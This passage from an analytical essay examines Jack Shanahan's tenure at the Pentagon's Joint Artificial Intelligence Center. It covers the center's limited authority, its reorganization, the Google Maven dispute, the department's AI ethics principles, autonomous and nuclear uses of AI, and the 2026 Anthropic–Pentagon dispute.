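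The researchers offered two remedies for this difficulty. The first was to give the center authority over the services' AI budgets and personnel. This would probably need action by Congress, which had recently been moving power over purchasing from the Pentagon's central offices back to the services. The second would work within the existing system. Each service would have a strong AI office, and the center's director would chair a council of their representatives. Under either option, the director would present to the deputy secretary's senior management forum at least once a year, and the deputy secretary could then order changes that the center could not.

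The second remedy would have required more change than it might seem. A brigadier general ran the Army's AI task force and a rear admiral ran the Navy's, but a captain, a much more junior officer, helped lead the Air Force's team. The Marine Corps group apparently had no instructions to work with the center. Tarraf and colleagues thought that if the Pentagon rejected both options, the center could still make progress, though more slowly, by setting standards and spreading good practice.

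Deasy called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique," according to Breaking Defense. He made no commitments, but said the department would consider it along with advice from the Defense Innovation Board and a national commission on AI.

### Buying authority and retirement

In May 2020, a little over a year after telling senators that he might be back, Shanahan called for the center to have its own acquisition authority, which would let it award contracts itself. The center had been buying through other organizations. That same month, the General Services Administration placed the Booz Allen order on its behalf.

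He had been less concerned about this in 2019. When asked whether he had met any roadblocks in buying technology, he answered "not at this point." The center was using existing contracts to avoid delaying its first three projects, and he thought the normal rules were flexible enough for people who knew them well. Maven had relied on one such person, Cukor, who was both an intelligence officer and a highly qualified buyer. Shanahan's change of position suggests that using others' contracts had worked for a few projects but would not work for many.

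Contracting power could have sped up the center's own projects, but it would not have solved the problem RAND emphasized, which was that the center could not steer anyone else's projects.

Shanahan left before learning whether he would get it. His plan to retire had become public in January 2020. He held his last public event as director on May 29, and Mulchandani took over as acting director on June 1. Marine Corps Lt. Gen. Michael Groen became the permanent director that fall.

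### What happened to the center

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, moved the center out from under the CIO and had the director report to the deputy secretary of defense. It also gave the director power to award up to $75 million a year in new contracts through fiscal year 2025. The new reporting line dealt with much of RAND's complaint about visibility, and the contracting power was close to what Shanahan had asked for. Lawmakers evidently agreed that the center was too weak, but they did not give it control over the services' AI budgets or staff.

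The center lasted only about another year in that form. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with the department's chief data officer, its Defense Digital Service and its main data analytics platform to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. RAND had expected a central AI organization to fade away after ten years or more, once AI had spread through the department. The JAIC lasted less than four years and ended well before AI had spread that far. The Pentagon kept its central role but moved it to a bigger office, which supports RAND's view that the department needed a central AI organization. Bringing in the data officials also made sense, since bad and inaccessible data had held up the center's projects from the beginning.

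In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the new office under the under secretary for research and engineering. By RAND's reasoning this was a step back, because the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, the official best able to settle disputes with the services. But some of RAND's interviewees had complained that the division of work between the JAIC and the research branch was unclear, and the move put one official in charge of both the new office and that branch.

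## What did he say in public about adopting AI and about ethics?

Shanahan could not order the services to use AI, so he had to persuade them. In speeches and interviews, he argued that the military must adopt AI quickly and that it could do so ethically without losing to less careful rivals. He had a good case for tools like the helicopter engine model, but a weaker one for using AI in combat.

### The case for adoption

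Around the end of 2019, Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center that the Pentagon was changing from "an industrial age, hardware-centric force to an information age, software-driven one." AI software needs new data and constant revision, whereas a hardware-centered military buys an aircraft and flies it for decades. He therefore wanted weapons programs to manage data as carefully as cost, schedule and performance. He expected the change to take generations, partly because AI could spread no faster than the cloud computing and networks it runs on.

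He explained the urgency of adopting AI at the Naval War College on December 12, 2019. He said China saw AI as a way to leap over America's military advantages, and its companies were "more than willing to help." In an interview afterwards, he asked what would happen if China had a fully AI-enabled force in 15 years and the United States did not (Steele, 2019, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*). He thought this would bring "an unacceptably high risk of failure," because future battles would move faster than any American troops had fought in two decades in the Middle East. In the 2020 talk that Blank paraphrased, he changed the period to 20 years and added that having a fully AI-enabled force would not guarantee an American victory.

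This is an argument for adopting AI as insurance. AI may not transform war, but if it does, the side without it will be in serious trouble. That is a good reason to start, but the Pentagon can't use it to decide how fast to go or which uses are worth the risk. "Fully AI-enabled" is also too vague for either country to know when it had reached that point.

Shanahan said at the college that the United States should speed up regardless of what China did, and that the two countries were in a strategic competition rather than an arms race. Two months later, at a Pentagon briefing, he said that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*.

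His practical advice was to start a project. He told the college there was "a chasm between thinking, writing and talking about AI, and doing it," and that nothing could replace diving in. Maven is evidence for this, since its founding team had no AI experts but had software in use within months. But this is a good way to learn only when mistakes have minor consequences. He also wanted more people who could think about how AI would affect society and international relations, and they would be unlikely to learn that from building a maintenance tool.

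### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested after discovering that the company was quietly working on Maven. They objected to Google being in the business of war and feared its AI would contribute to deaths on the battlefield, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract. It then pledged not to use AI in weaponry (O'Brien, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*, 2026). Around the same time it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. Senior defense officials criticized the company for refusing to help its own country's military while continuing to work in China.

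In February 2019 Shanahan told reporters that Google was an exception and that most companies were enthusiastic, FedScoop reported. He said his staff now made sure both sides understood what the Pentagon would use a model for. Defense Daily's *Pentagon To Be More Transparent With AI Program Objectives, JAIC Director Says* reported that he would be more open about the aims of AI programs, to attract companies that did not usually work with the military.

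He gave a fuller account on November 5, 2019, at a Washington conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recorded in DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Speaks at AI Public Conference* (2019). In FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*, he said the biggest lesson was probably "transparency and a willingness to talk about what each side is trying to achieve." He said neither Google nor the Pentagon had paid enough attention to how the project looked, and that "wild stories and assumptions" had spread. He insisted that Maven was not a weapons project, although its official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He also said that Google's leaders and engineers had supported the work, and that some of the engineers felt ostracized when colleagues criticized them for it.

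Shanahan called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine." He said it would have happened to another team if it had not happened to his, and he was glad it came before a war or crisis in which the Pentagon urgently needed help.

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, was on the same stage and wanted to "set the record straight." Shanahan blamed poor communication, but Walker said Google had lacked rules for deciding what work to accept. It had pressed "the reset button" on Maven until it could write its own AI principles and set up a way to review projects. The decision concerned one contract, and Google was still working with the military on many other things. In FedScoop's account, neither man answered the employees who did not want Google to help fight wars at all.

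More openness would have helped with some of the protesters. People who discover a secret military project at their own company are likely to assume the worst, and a plain description could have reassured anyone who thought Maven's software fired weapons. But a frank explanation gives people who object to the work's purpose a firmer reason to object. Maven helped analysts find people and vehicles in drone video, and the military could use what they found to plan strikes, so it was reasonable to fear that the work would contribute to deaths. Shanahan came close to recognizing this problem when he said Maven was controversial only to "some people who just don't like what we're doing," a group that had helped end the contract.

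Openness can at least make the disagreement surface earlier, so that a company decides before it signs a contract and employees can ask for other work. Blank mentioned that companies used to keep separate "federal systems divisions" that worked only for the government. This would satisfy employees who don't want to do military work themselves, but not those who want their employer to do none.

Later events support Walker's claim that Google had left a contract without giving up on defense work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel a government version of Google's Gemini (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) lists Google among four AI companies with close military ties, citing records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

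### The five ethics principles

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on the study behind the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). On February 24, 2020, Deasy announced that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to adopt the principles, Navy Times (2020) reported.

Under the Department of Defense's principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people use appropriate judgment and care and remain accountable for the AI. "Equitable" means that the department tries to minimize unintended bias. Traceable AI has data and methods that can be audited, and the staff who work with it understand how it was made. A reliable system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life. Governable AI can, in the department's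 words, "detect and avoid unintended consequences," and people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

The principles do not forbid any particular use of AI. The Associated Press wrote, in Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), that the principles fell short of stronger limits. They mostly tell the department how to build and run a system, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever is in charge. The "governable" principle is the easiest to enforce, because a tester can check whether the off switch works.

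The JAIC started its first projects a year before it had these principles. In February 2019, Shanahan said the board's work was very important but "doesn't stop us from going forward," because the department already considered human judgment, the law and accountability whenever it introduced a technology. That September he was looking for someone who was part ethicist and part technical standards expert to check that developers followed the rules. He wanted outside help later with "deeper philosophical questions," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

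When the Pentagon adopted the principles, it made the JAIC responsible for coordinating their use across the department. The center was already running working groups with the services and outside experts. FedScoop reported that by Shanahan's last day, the center had a team working out how to apply the principles and was testing a "responsible AI champions" program. The program was meant to get people on different product teams to raise ethical questions. This was sensible, since teams make important choices about data and testing long before anyone outside reviews the finished tool. The program was still a pilot when he left, only three months after the principles took effect.

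He told the Combating Terrorism Center that if the military could not perform a mission ethically with AI, it would not use AI for that mission. He did not say who would decide, or name a mission that this rule had excluded.

### Speed and caution

Shanahan's main safeguard was to start with uses of AI where failure would do little harm. On a panel at the U.S. Naval Academy, he said that narrow projects also made results easier to assess, according to *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on 'Low Consequence' Applications*, a Pentagon news story reposted by Conservative Daily News. He said AI was not ready for nuclear command or missile defense. He promised that the department would not use "unsafe or insufficiently tested technology for mission-critical applications," and would wait for substantial evidence that a system worked.

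But he stretched the idea of low consequences. Groll (2019) reported in *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle* that Shanahan's "lower consequence missions" included getting artillery support to troops faster. The label is defensible in that soldiers would still ask for the fire and the software would only speed up their request, but a wrong coordinate could kill them or civilians nearby, and a faster process leaves less time to notice the error.

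His promise about testing also depended on methods that barely existed. Tarraf and colleagues found in the RAND study that the available ways of testing AI were nowhere close to ensuring that it would perform well and safely, especially where lives depended on it. If they were right, waiting for substantial evidence would keep AI out of many combat systems for years. Shanahan could reply that the rule was meant to do this, and that easier projects would give testers practice. In May 2020 he said the JAIC would become the "gold standard" for testing AI and outdo Silicon Valley. FedScoop noted that most AI was still vulnerable to unusual data, including junk an enemy supplies on purpose. Testers would get little practice with that problem from easier projects such as helicopter maintenance.

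Shanahan also wanted to field early versions fast. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, a statement to a Senate forum, he wrote that there was "no inherent contradiction" between speed and careful testing, as long as developers, testers and users worked together continuously and tried new tools in experiments and wargames before relying on them (Shanahan, 2023). He added that leaders would also have to know which risks they were accepting and who had the authority to accept them.

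Shanahan's method works when users can see a mistake and correct it. An analyst watching the video could notice that Maven's software had missed a woman in a burqa, but a soldier who has seconds to act on a targeting recommendation may not catch such an error. User feedback is also a poor way to find rare failures, because users may not see one until it has serious consequences. The method therefore suits office work and maintenance much better than combat.

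He also told the Combating Terrorism Center that countries that used AI safely and ethically would do better in the long run. Authoritarian governments find it easier to get companies to cooperate and to field technology without rigorous tests, he said, but those advantages would be temporary. He offered no evidence, but the claim is plausible, because troops stop using tools that fail, and allies and companies are more willing to help a military they trust. But a war could start while the other side has its temporary lead, which is the danger in his own China scenario. He can hold both views only if careful testing doesn't delay the United States much. His 2023 statement gives some support for this, since he wrote that China's military was having similar trouble using AI at scale.

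On January 15, 2020, after meetings with NATO officials in Brussels, Shanahan warned that arguments over rules and ethics could leave some European countries "immobilized" on military AI, FedScoop reported. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD AI Leader Wants Closer Collaboration With NATO*, he said that China was using AI for censorship and selling AI-enabled weapons, and that Russia was more willing to disregard ethical norms. He feared that allied forces could no longer work together if only some of them adopted AI.

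The warning was consistent with his praise for a 15-month ethics study, because the JAIC had kept building during that study and he wanted the Europeans to do the same. In May he was less critical of them, saying that NATO allies were interested in "lower-consequences, lower-threat use cases" and that some suspected the United States of being too focused on lethal weapons. He had told his own department to start with the same kind of use cases. By then the JAIC was turning to warfighting, so the allies' suspicion was understandable.

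### Autonomous weapons

In February 2019 Shanahan said that neither the JAIC nor Maven was anywhere close to "the full autonomy question," and that a human would always be accountable. At Georgetown University that September, he said that American weapons would use AI and that he expected it to save lives and help deter war. Breaking Defense reported that a person would still make the final decision to use lethal force. One early use he suggested was a small drone to help troops clear a cave. The military would test it thoroughly before producing it in large numbers.

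Shanahan favored adopting AI, except in nuclear command and control. An article had proposed that America build a "dead hand" like the Soviet Union's, a system that could order a nuclear strike if the country's leaders were dead. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said.

He did not want a treaty on other AI weapons. He thought "arms control" was an unhelpful term for a largely commercial technology, and preferred to begin with international rules and norms of behavior. Breaking Defense pointed out that norms do not bind the United States as formal arms control does. His reason is not entirely convincing, because a treaty can restrict military use of a technology that businesses also use, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. But he was right that software would be much harder for inspectors to count than missiles.

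### His views since retirement

Shanahan continued to call for speed. In his 2023 statement he urged the Pentagon to make "bigger AI bets" and warned that avoiding risk led to irrelevance. He also wrote that, at this early stage, testing might matter even more for AI than for other military systems. He argued that Washington and Beijing were each rushing because they believed the other was, and proposed official and unofficial talks between them. He discussed the unofficial US-China talks and the Pentagon's difficulty balancing speed with safety in a DefenseScoop interview, which CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) dates to March 9, 2026.

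Shanahan has become more worried about AI and nuclear weapons. In 2019 he was mainly concerned about machines controlling a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) wrote that this danger was well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He was now more worried that AI elsewhere in the military, including computer vision from Project Maven, could shape what leaders believe during a crisis without their knowing it. A small error could spread through connected systems, and people under pressure tend to trust machines too much. He considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for critical work such as nuclear intelligence analysis, and wanted analysts to disclose any use of them in assessments that support nuclear planning.

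The Pentagon's leaders have kept Shanahan's urgency but not all of his caution. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Lopez, grouping it with "social justice infusions." Under the 2020 principles, equitable AI had meant reducing unintended bias, which would cover military problems such as a model that fails to recognize women in burqas. Hegseth also counted barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" and set up a team that could waive requirements not set by law. Shanahan had long complained about bureaucracy, but he had treated testing as part of delivering AI.

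Hegseth added that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." He was referring to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to a Semafor report cited in Forecast International's *Anthropic and the U.S. DoD* (2026). Claude was already running on classified networks, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

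On February 26, 2026, Shanahan wrote that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon against Anthropic after Maven, but that he sympathized with Anthropic, more than he had with Google in 2018, O'Brien reported. He called both of Anthropic's limits reasonable. Marcus reprinted the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. In it, Shanahan responded to mass surveillance with "No thanks" and wrote that no language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it."

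His two positions can be reconciled. Google left a project that he did not regard as a weapons program, while Anthropic was willing to keep working with the military and refused two uses that he also opposed. In 2019 he wanted the Pentagon and companies to explain themselves better. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he instead wanted government, industry and academia to agree on rules for all the most advanced models, according to Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*. Shared rules can address objections to particular uses, which better explanations could not. They also partly meet the Pentagon's complaint, since no single company would set the limits.

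The Pentagon did not take his advice. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk that February, which in practice bars defense contractors from doing business with it, and the company sued. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic that summer, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).
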